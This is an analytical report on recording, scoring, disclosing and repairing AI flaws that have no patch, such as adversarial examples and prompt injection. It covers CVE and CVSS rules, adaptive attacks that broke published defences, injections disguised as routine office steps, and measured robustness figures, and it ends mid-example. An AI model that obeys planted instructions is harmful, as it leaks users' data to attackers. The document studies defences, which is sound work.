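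## Recording, scoring and publishing flaws that have no patch

Security teams use public vulnerability records mainly to find out what to patch, so a flaw that nobody can patch is awkward to record. If a scanner detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, for example, it can look up the known flaws in that version and advise the owner to install a newer one. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), who worked at the institute that runs CERT/CC, use this example in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* to explain the assumptions behind these records. Their paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers.

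Once a flaw has an identifier, organizations are often obliged to patch it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists only flaws with identifiers, and federal civilian agencies told to patch all known vulnerabilities usually take that to mean the ones in the NVD. Many companies have similar policies. A flaw with an identifier but no patch would stay on their lists of flaws to patch indefinitely.

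The rules for assigning identifiers are less demanding. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available. A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, but it can use dates instead of version numbers, and listing the fixed versions is recommended but not required. The program also has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. The main obstacle is therefore what security teams expect to do with a record.

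### One attack, several models

Even the date of a reported vulnerability is hard to use when the model is hosted. Musser and colleagues note that a vulnerability may be short-lived if a company keeps retraining its model on new data. If the company instead runs many locally adjusted copies, an attack or defence that works on one copy may fail on another. A customer who reads that an assistant was vulnerable in March can't tell from a version number whether the vendor has changed the model since.

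The output can also vary from one run to the next. A planted instruction might succeed in 30 attempts out of 100, but the CVE Program doesn't require a record to include a success rate. A researcher can put the rate in the description, but a scanner is unlikely to use it there.

Counting these flaws is harder still. Suppose one paragraph of text hijacks email assistants from four companies, each built on a different model. Products that share vulnerable code get one identifier, and any others should each get their own. Separately trained models can fail on the same input without sharing any code, so this rule suggests four identifiers.

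Another rule covers products that inherit a flaw from a shared functionality or specification. Each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the functionality; otherwise, they all share one. When the authority is uncertain, it should assign separate identifiers. Thacker, who thinks developers can usually prevent the harm by restricting what the model may do, would presumably count four flaws. Someone who thinks no application can use a language model securely would have to count one, shared by nearly every product that contains such a model. The products built on Anthropic's Model Context Protocol received separate identifiers, which is correct if developers can use the protocol safely.

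It can be unclear whether different wordings of an attack on one product exploit one flaw or several. Flaws that a vendor can fix independently should get different identifiers, but an authority that can't tell whether they are independent should assign only one. Even the vendor may not know before retraining whether a fix for one jailbreak will also stop another. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the authority may assign a new identifier or keep the old one. The number of identifiers issued for an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how many underlying flaws it has.

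### Three early records

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a note on adversarial examples in classifiers trained by *gradient descent*, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and warned that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it with enough effort. In the cases it knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. One of its examples was a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road of a closed course.

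CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training the model on adversarial examples and adding other safeguards around it. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that they fail. CERT/CC warned that two other popular defences, cleaning up the input and hiding the model's gradients, fail against an attacker who knows about them. It notified no vendors because the note was generic, and it left the severity fields blank.

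The note states the cause more definitely than the research justifies. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier for their constructed data, regardless of training method. Ilyas and colleagues also obtained considerable robustness from ordinary training after they changed the data. Most of the models that researchers have attacked were trained with gradient descent, but that doesn't show that gradient descent causes the vulnerability. The note's formal definition also states that an attacker can find a misclassified input closer to the original than "some arbitrary" distance $\varepsilon$. If this means every $\varepsilon$, it is false wherever the robustness $\rho(f,x)$ is above zero, because no adversarial example is closer to $x$ than $\rho(f,x)$.

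The second record appeared eleven days later and concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial spam filter. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect the scores that the filter wrote into email headers, use them to train a copy of its model, and use the copy to learn how to write emails that would score well. The attack combined model extraction with adversarial examples.

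Proofpoint disputed how much the flaw mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company said that the copied score was an interim one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a second engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. But the company acknowledged that the flaw affected all versions of Email Protection.

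Proofpoint's remedy was for customers to configure the product so that messages to non-existent recipients no longer produced automatic replies containing the scores. Customers could also remove the scores from headers. Neither step changed the model. Thacker recommends this kind of repair for prompt injection.

The standard fields also suited the flaw poorly. In the older-format data in the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, the vendor, product and version are all listed as "n/a". The description gives a date instead of a version, covering the product "through 2019-09-08". NIST filed the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", which describes neither leaking scores nor training a copy from them.

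As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only this one CVE entry about a machine learning model. Spring and colleagues mention another candidate, CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, but the case looks much like ordinary vulnerability handling because Apple acknowledged a flaw in its own product and fixed it. Even counting both entries, models were almost absent from the CVE list, which had about 140,000 entries by August 2020.

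### Vulnerability or weakness

Spring and colleagues tested VU#425163 against the CVE rules of the time. Under the first rule, an issue is a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, but nobody owns gradient descent. The second rule concerned violations of a product's security policy, and they suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rates could serve as that policy. For example, if a malware detector is allowed to miss one malicious file in a hundred, an attacker who makes it miss most of them has violated the policy. They added that security analysts find statistical policies like this difficult to reason about.

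The third rule allowed an authority to recognise a vulnerability if the reported flaw had a negative impact, which seemed likely in at least some products. Since nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, the counting rule called for a single identifier. One precedent was MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. It has an identifier because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues concluded that the note also seemed to deserve an identifier under the rules.

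Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless preferred to call the flaw a weakness, because gradient descent has no owner and attackers can't reach every model trained with it. They added that many organisations must promptly fix anything that has an identifier, while the only known remedy was to add other safeguards. This third reason concerns how people would respond to the label, not whether the flaw belongs to a particular product, and it would apply equally to a flaw that was plainly a vulnerability. MD5 doesn't raise this difficulty, because developers can switch to a stronger algorithm. The paper makes no final recommendation.

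An identifier for a particular trained model would be easier to use. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two widely available person-detection models. A record about those models could recommend infrared cameras, since a pattern that fools them is much harder to make, or a mandatory staff uniform. The drawback is that every released system would have open entries, because the researchers believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. They expected several hundred records a year, far fewer than the 20,000 identifiers assigned in 2019, but worried that some researchers would stop sharing their models to avoid the stigma.

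Entries in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses describe types of flaw, so they do not need to identify who owns a flaw. CWE-1039 covers an automated recognition mechanism with "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations". Under this entry, the fault lies in how the mechanism handles altered inputs, which a product's designer can influence. CERT/CC instead blamed the training algorithm.

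CWE-1427 classifies prompt injection as a failure of *neutralisation*, the step in which a program makes input harmless before using it, and places it under the older entry for command injection. This classification treats the behaviour as a programmer's omission, but the entry's description supports the expected-property view. According to the copy of MITRE's text in *CWE 1427*, kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious prompts from others. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection also applies here.

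The mailbox attack may not belong under this entry. According to the catalogue's guidance, which CIRCL reproduces, a different weakness might be the root cause if the application built its prompt from a third-party source that it shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The guidance includes the same warning about jailbreaks. Two analysts could therefore file the same leaking assistant under different weaknesses, and anyone who counts prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 will probably miss some.

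### Scoring an attack that works some of the time

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage follows in a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues scored VU#425163 at the maximum of 10.0, because an attacker can sometimes fool a classifier over a network, with no account and no action by the user, and the worst case is a car that changes lanes and crashes. They doubted that this score was reasonable and suspected that the problem was with CVSS, which also has critics in fields such as medical devices and robotics.

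The score depends almost entirely on the product one imagines. If the same classifier sorts family photographs and the only damage is a wrong label, version 3.1 of the formula gives 5.3, assuming the attack is just as easy and the loss of integrity is low. If a wrong label has no security impact, the score is 0. A training algorithm has no single worst case, because its users include makers of both cars and photo albums. Spring and colleagues preferred a method that sets priorities separately for each affected group.

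Unreliable attacks cause a different problem. For the mailbox assistant, suppose the stranger's email can expose all the confidential data but cause no other damage, and that the harm stays within the assistant. The score is then the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The part for damage is $6.42 \times 0.56 \approx 3.60$. The part for ease of attack is

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times c \times 0.85 \times 0.85,$$

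where the three factors of 0.85 stand for an attack over the network, without privileges and without any action by the victim. The factor $c$ is 0.77 if the *attack complexity* is low and 0.44 if it is high, and these are the only two options. Low complexity gives $3.60 + 3.89$, which rounds up to 7.5, and high complexity gives $3.60 + 2.22$, which rounds up to 5.9.

An attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, and high complexity if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model's random choice of words is arguably such a condition. But the formula doesn't include the success rate, so an attack that works 90% of the time and one that works 40% of the time could both score 7.5, both score 5.9, or score differently, depending on the scorer's judgment. The lower score moves the flaw from the "high" band to "medium", which can change how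 soon a company acts.

The Proofpoint entry shows how such decisions can change a flaw's severity rating. Proofpoint scored the flaw at 3.7, or low, by counting high attack complexity, a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. Counting a small loss of integrity as well, because crafted emails can get a better verdict than they should, raises the score to 4.8, or medium. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw at 3.7 under CVSS version 3 but 4.3, also medium, under version 2.

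### What has changed since 2025

In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The draft covered prompt injection and model files that exploit errors in the software that loads them. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications and not in the models, which is close to Thacker's view. The minutes also record a need for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. CERT/CC's analysts had disagreed with the rules on this question five years earlier.

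The general rules changed on 25 August 2026. None of the listed changes is specific to AI, but several affect reports about it. Authorities should now treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they lead to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. This might include an assistant that sends email without asking unless the customer finds the setting that prevents it. Authorities must also offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would stop anyone from publishing the record. A vendor that takes requests only through a confidential bounty loses its first opportunity to assign the identifier.

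The vendor's classification also affects what a researcher can do next. If the vendor agrees that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, she can now ask an authority of last resort without opening a dispute. If the vendor says the behaviour is expected, she has to open one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. She can therefore get a second opinion more easily after publishing than before, which gives her a reason to publish in a system that otherwise encourages private reporting.

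Much of the CVE Program's attention to AI in 2026 has gone to models that find flaws in ordinary software, the subject of a July forum for which more than 700 people registered. According to the program's notes on the forum (CVE Program, 2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable distinguished identifying a vulnerability from prioritising it. A CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first. If security teams consistently treated CVE identifiers only as names, assigning one to a flaw that has no patch would do little harm.

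The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would also let leading AI companies assign identifiers as researchers, because their models may find flaws faster than existing processes can handle them. An official of the US agency that funds the program expects AI to accelerate the growth in reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. More reports about ordinary software will leave triage staff with less time for disputed reports about models.

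### Whether to publish an attack before anyone can fix it

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret so the vendor can prepare a fix. If no fix is coming, the reason for secrecy is less clear. Bargury (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argues that blocking one prompt does little for users, because somebody will find another, often the same day. Announcing that the vulnerability is "fixed" then makes customers feel safer than they are.

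Bargury takes a strong form of the expected-property view: "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." He uses this view to argue for more publicity, whereas vendors tend to use it to close reports. In his view, every AI agent trades some safety for power, and customers can judge the trade only if they see what an attacker can do. He compares injections to malware. Defenders share the *hash* of each new malicious program as soon as they can. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets other people's software recognise the file. Nobody reports the program privately to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability in the operating system.

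The comparison is weakest on what defenders would share. A hash helps them recognise a malicious file without giving anyone the means to run it, but anyone can copy a published prompt and attack with it. Sharing a hash of the prompt would help little, because an attacker can change the hash by changing one word. A researcher can still publish a demonstration without the exact text, which would give customers most of what Bargury wants them to have.

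Bargury also makes an exception for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which he thinks researchers should still report privately. This exception covers many of the Copilot cases. If Reprompt's finders had published it on the day they reported it, anyone who read about it could have used it until Microsoft fixed it months later. Aim's silence about EchoLeak protected users in the same way. Bargury's argument is therefore about reports that contain only a new wording.

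Even for flaws that have no patch, private reports may be more useful now than when Bargury wrote. If a model obeys most planted instructions, its developer learns very little from one more example. Developers now claim that their models resist nearly all planted instructions, and an example that still works is rarer and more useful for training. A report helps only if the developer uses it, and Bargury's objection to calling the problem "fixed" would still apply afterwards.

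Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about secrecy. One thought that flaws without a patch should be kept more secret, since publication makes attacks more likely and users have nothing to install. Another thought they should be kept less secret, because secrecy is useful mainly for getting a patch written, and users who know about the problem can protect themselves in other ways. Musser and colleagues report no consensus on whether or how coordinated disclosure should change.

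Both arguments depend on what users can do with the information. A company that learns its mailbox assistant can leak contracts can disconnect it from the contracts folder the same day, so early warning helps. Someone whose face appears in a police recognition system can do almost nothing, so publishing a working attack mainly helps attackers. Both arguments also depend on how soon attackers would find the method on their own. If they would find it within days, as Bargury suggests for prompts, a three-month embargo protects users only for those days.

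Researchers who study attacks on models haven't traditionally used embargoes. Spring and colleagues call this practice "zero notification", because the researchers publish without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the practice would clash with the norms of security staff once model flaws had identifiers, but they wouldn't predict the outcome. It is also hard to know whom to warn about a general flaw like VU#425163, because no public list shows which products use which algorithms. The same problem arises when one prompt works on many companies' models.

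### Reasons not to look

Several workshop participants thought flaws in AI attract more attention than many ordinary software flaws, which gives companies a strong reason to keep quiet about them. Disclosure rules also matter only if someone has found a flaw, and Musser and colleagues add that some organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems and may spend too little on finding them. They don't measure how common this is, and they note that other kinds of software have had the same problem.

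Assigning identifiers to flaws that have no patch could discourage companies from recording them, because a company that must promptly fix every recorded vulnerability has little reason to record one it can't fix. The interviews with practitioners suggest that many companies hadn't looked for such flaws, so an empty record may mean that a company was reluctant to record them, didn't know about them or hadn't been attacked.

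Public collections at the time contained correspondingly few attacks. In September 2022, the AI Incident Database had four incidents tagged as deliberate or expected, and Musser and colleagues considered only one a clear malicious attack on a model. They also thought the 15 case studies in MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems were probably a severe undercount. Participants from industry and government wanted a trusted place to share such information confidentially. Many also wanted developers to disclose important trade-offs, such as those between security and performance, but did not want every vulnerability made public.

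Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They use the word "flaw" so that people can report problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and offer legal protection to those who report in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it may affect. This would help with attacks that transfer between models, because a researcher whose prompt works on four companies' models would no longer have to find four contacts and satisfy four sets of rules.

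Such a system would also let someone record a jailbreak without first deciding whether it is a defect. A form designed for models could have fields for the success rate and the test date, which CVE records don't require. The system wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid looking for flaws, though legal duties to report might. If a report goes to every affected developer at once, someone still has to decide how long they should keep it secret when there is no patch to wait for.

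## What repair consists of and how its success is measured

Suppose the vendor of the mailbox assistant accepts the report and wants a fix. The model's developer could retrain the model to ignore planted instructions. The vendor could filter the text that goes into the model, stop the assistant from sending email on its own, or make it ask the employee first. The vendor could also leave the product unchanged and add a warning to the manual. Most of these repairs make the attack succeed less often without ruling it out.

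Much of the evidence on how such repairs fail comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, usually measured against a fixed list of known attacks. The paper instead used *adaptive* attacks, which change in response to the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to write a better prompt. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

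The automated attackers had ample computing power and could sometimes see a defence's confidence scores, which a stranger sending email can't see. Security researchers commonly make such assumptions because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, however much effort it takes. Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time.

### Retraining the model

For a classifier, *adversarial training* means attacking the model throughout its training and teaching it the right answer each time. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $L$ for its loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every input:

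$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum corresponds to the attack and the outer minimum to training. Developers usually can't calculate the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by changing the input in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. With ten steps, each update of the weights takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

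Under this formula, the model trains only on changes of size $\varepsilon$ or less, as defined by the chosen measure. A phishing detector trained on shifts of up to 3% per pixel has therefore not been trained to handle a cropped logo. Robustness also reduces accuracy on some data, as Tsipras and colleagues proved.

Collecting attacks in advance and training on those takes less computation. Nasr and colleagues tested three language-model defences that train on attacks their developers had generated. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of injections, but an adaptive search raised this to 96%. Attacks on the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time. Many of the successful prompts imitated system messages. Researchers had seen the same failure in image classifiers. Only training that kept computing new attacks against the current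 model made those classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, brings language models closer to this. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red and a group of defender models train at the same time. GPT-Red receives a reward for causing a valid failure. A defender receives one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This version has no $\varepsilon$. Nobody can list every email a stranger might write, so the attacks GPT-Red finds take the place of the inner maximum.

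After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The self-play alone took as much computing power as some of the company's largest training jobs of that stage. OpenAI found no loss of capability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, though only its own tests are the source for this result. The conflict between accuracy and robustness may therefore be less of an obstacle here than in the classifier theorem. A company that pays to use the model in its mailbox assistant couldn't do this training itself and has to wait for the next release.

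An early version of GPT-Red discovered a method called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The name suggests that the method imitates the model's private reasoning. OpenAI knows about the method and has trained later models on GPT-Red's attacks, but Help Net Security reports only that it now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. A software vendor would not call a flaw in a file server fixed if the patched server still let through one malicious request in twenty.

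A later model can also lose some of the gains. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026. OpenAI had noticed that both resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. Ordinary software has regressions too, but its developers can usually rerun the test that once failed and keep the corrected lines of code, which have no equivalent in a retrained model.

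### Filters and extra instructions

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text before it reaches the main model or checks the main model's answer. The assistant's vendor can add one without access to the main model's weights, so a filter is among the quickest repairs. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. They got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

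Many of the prompts that got through looked like ordinary office messages. One presented deleting a file as a routine step that company policy required after someone moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to stop this would also stop many real notices. OpenAI has accepted a similar problem with its safeguards against misuse for hacking, which also hinder legitimate users. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on those models, says that these safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. OpenAI lets legitimate users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

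Some vendors try to protect the model by adding a few words to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are very easy to add. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks raised it above 95% for both defences.

MELON, another of the twelve defences, relies on a test that the attacker doesn't know about. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model tries to take the same actions again, they probably came from a planted instruction rather than the user. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the test and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. A vendor that relies on such a secret has to assume that no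 former employee or published paper will reveal it.

Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which matters because real attackers, such as the makers of the phishing pages described earlier, often use simple methods. But the vendor can't close the mailbox report on these grounds if a patient attacker could still get the contracts.

### Taking permissions away

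None of the twelve defences limits what an application may do once an attack gets through. Five of the fourteen researchers who broke them had also worked on CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a design that sets such limits. It leaves the model unchanged and puts ordinary software between the model and its tools.

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of today's email. One model receives only her request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches today's messages, passes them to a second model, which has no tools, to be summarised, and displays the result. Only the second model receives the stranger's hidden paragraph, which can distort the summary. The program contains no step that sends email, and text in the messages cannot add one.

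Other requests require the assistant to send something. If she asks it to send Ben the contract he mentioned, the program must get the contract's name from an email, which an attacker may have written. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the sending tool runs, the software checks this record against a policy, such as a rule that contracts go only to people who already have access to them. If the message would break the rule, the software can block it or ask the employee.

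*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that grants permissions to the whole system. A sandbox that allows outgoing email also allows the attacker's email if it looks plausible, whereas CaMeL checks each action separately. CaMeL's checks don't depend on recognising an attacker's wording, so of these repairs it is the closest to the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection.

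The assistant's vendor can build such a layer even if another company controls the model, but someone has to write policies that stop the contracts from leaking without keeping employees from doing their work. The design also can't handle requests like "Do whatever my manager's email asks", because the separation prevents the assistant from taking instructions from an email. CaMeL also doesn't help with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where the attacker only wants to change the score.

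*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python. Even the restricted version lets a variable change type while the program runs, lets errors redirect the program, and lets a program inspect its own structure. These features make it hard to prove in advance where data can go. The guarantee therefore depends on the software that enforces the rules, which can have ordinary bugs that engineers know how to fix.

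### Asking the user, or changing only the manual

Adding a confirmation step is easy for the vendor, but the step takes employees' time and attention. Its security also depends on whether ordinary software or the model triggers it. If ordinary software stops every outgoing message until the employee clicks a button, a planted instruction can't bypass the step. OpenAI instead trains GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI can update this policy quickly, and developers can adapt it to their applications. But the model then helps decide whether the employee is asked, and an attacker may already have misled it.

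The employee also has to be able to recognise a bad request. The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues describe often presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to take before finishing the user's task. If a confirmation box repeats that explanation, the explanation may work on the employee as well as it did on the model. She has a much better chance of spotting the attack if the box shows an unfamiliar address above a list of attached contracts. She is also more likely to read the boxes closely if she sees one a week rather than forty a day.

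A vendor can quickly change its documentation, as Anthropic did for the Model Context Protocol, but the product stays the same and readers have to make the repair themselves. New documentation can help a developer correct a setting they had misunderstood. It does very little for the employee with the mailbox assistant, because she can't see white text on a white background. The only safe advice would be not to ask for summaries of email from strangers.

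### What 97.13% measures

Engineers can check a permission by confirming that the software refuses a forbidden action. To check a retrained model or a filter, they have to attack the product many times and count how many attacks succeed. A vendor that says it fixed a vulnerability with retraining or a filter usually means that fewer attacks now succeed.

A recent example is OpenAI's scores for robustness to indirect prompt injection, which were 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users. 鲍 reports them in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The original document is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026.

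OpenAI had described the measure in August, when it added similar results to its GPT-5.6 card. The attacker, GPT-Red, controls a single message and, in the indirect tests, tries to make the model do something outside the user's request. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the model. If the October figure follows the same method, 2.87% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. This rate doesn't measure the share of users who are safe or the share of situations in which the model resists every attack.

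Progress since GPT-5.6 has been uneven. In August, TechRepublic reported indirect attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the tests are comparable, Sol's rate has since fallen by about a quarter, while Luna's has risen to 4.20%. GPT-Red may have changed in the meantime, and a stronger attacker would succeed more often against an unchanged model.

The choice of attacker can affect the measured attack success rate more than the choice of model. According to The Decoder, in a replica of an earlier public test, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. Someone who had only the human results would have thought the model fairly safe.

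*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) also gives indirect-injection results, measured as the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The table shows how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score varies from test to test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks resisted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Known injections through connected applications | 100.0% | OpenAI |
| Stronger injections through search and function calls | 91.0% | OpenAI |
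| Direct injections by GPT-Red | about 99.95% | TechRepublic |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 96.23% | TechRepublic |
| Indirect injections, up to 15 attempts | 80.0% | Schneier |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. The first is the least informative about future attacks, because attackers can use new ones. GPT-Red's attacks are new, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist injections, so the model was tested against an attacker it had trained with. The last test doesn't have this problem, and on it GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5, which failed 20.8% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests of direct injections, however, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.

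OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks another way, by the model's worst-case results against attackers who adapt over a conversation. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5, and the GPT-6 models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of attacker effort tested.

### What happens after many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If GPT-6 Sol's attack success rate were 2.87% and all attempts were independent and equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be

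$$1 - 0.9713^{25} \approx 0.52.$$

After 100 attempts it would be about 95%. A model with 97.13% robustness would then be only a modest obstacle.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the chance could be much lower or higher than 52%. Some targets are harder than others. In an extreme case, 2.87% of assistants might follow every planted instruction and the rest might follow none. An attacker who sent 25 emails to one assistant would then still have a 2.87% chance of success.

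The figures Schneier reports for Anthropic's models show a milder form of this. Claude Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts, which would imply about 3.0% within 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, a single-attempt rate of 0.5% would imply 7.2%, but the measured rate was 5.5%. Rounding alone cannot explain these differences. They probably arise because failures cluster in the easier scenarios.

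Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees how the assistant answered can improve the next email. Later attempts may therefore be far more dangerous than the first. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues worked this way. In the part of the study that compared both kinds of attacker directly, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together eventually succeeded in every scenario. A single success among hundreds of failures would barely change the average per attempt, but it is what matters to the owner of the contracts.

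The vendor may also notice repeated attempts. Willison describes a test in which people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. The number of messages led Google to suspend the account, and a real attacker would also have to avoid triggering a suspension.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true attack success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, an assistant with a rate of 0.05% would still have about a one in twenty chance of resisting all 6,000. An attacker who sent one email to each of 100,000 such assistants would succeed about 50 times. Nasr and colleagues make the more general point that failing to break a defence in tests doesn't prove it robust. Willison thinks the developers' training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where an injection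 could do irreversible damage.

### Which repair each classification favours

Someone who classifies the mailbox report as a defect expects a repair to fix the problem permanently. This is a reasonable expectation if the fault is in the application, because an engineer can remove a permission and show that the assistant no longer sends the email. It is less reasonable if the report contains only a new wording of an attack. The vendor can add that wording to a filter or to the training data, confirm that the researcher's attack now fails and close the report, even though a paraphrase might still succeed. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. Such retesting is informative only if the tester also tries new attacks designed to get around the repair.

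The expected-property view can lead to opposite responses. If planted instructions will always work some of the time, the assistant's vendor has a strong reason to limit its permissions, as CaMeL does. The model's developer can argue from the same premise that nothing is wrong and leave the design to someone else. The response probably depends less on how someone thinks language models work than on whether they are responsible for the application.

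Some evidence suggests that attitude affects repair even when a repair is feasible. Most of the language-processing vendors that Boucher's team contacted did not make even the partial repairs, though this may be partly because the team notified them informally.

OpenAI's record suggests that a developer can make progress on a vulnerability it doesn't expect to eliminate. The company wrote in 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it has since worked extensively to make it rarer. On its test of known injections through connected applications, the score rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the older model's tendency to follow injected instructions was therefore avoidable, regardless of how OpenAI classified it. Repair also became more feasible, because a strong automated attacker like GPT-Red helped make the later training possible.

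A better test would record what a vendor's staff think of a behaviour before anyone reports it, then compare their decisions on repairs of similar cost. The interview studies asked about attitudes but did not follow participants to a later repair, and the public disputes show vendors' decisions without their private reasoning. The available evidence supports the weaker claim that vendors sometimes leave feasible repairs undone, but it doesn't establish that their view of the technology is the reason.

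## Who accepts the remaining risk, and what the law allows

Most repairs don't stop every attack, so someone has to decide whether to keep the product running. When an organisation makes this decision formally, it estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, multiplies the two, and compares the result with the cost of a defence. A named person with authority over the product then accepts the risk or pays for the defence. That person reviews the decision on a set date, or sooner if something changes.

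Musser and colleagues recommend a risk management framework that covers a model's whole life. Their questions for the organisation include what other safeguards are available and how to choose between taking a vulnerable feature offline and leaving it in place with mitigations. They also ask which decision is best for the product's users. An organisation must decide whose harm to count before it can answer that question by comparing harm with cost.

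### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a vendor sells the mailbox assistant to 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of a leak through a planted instruction, so the vendor should expect ten leaks a year. Each leak costs the customer €200,000 and the vendor €30,000 in refunds and lost renewals. A defence that would prevent eight of the ten leaks costs €1 million a year.

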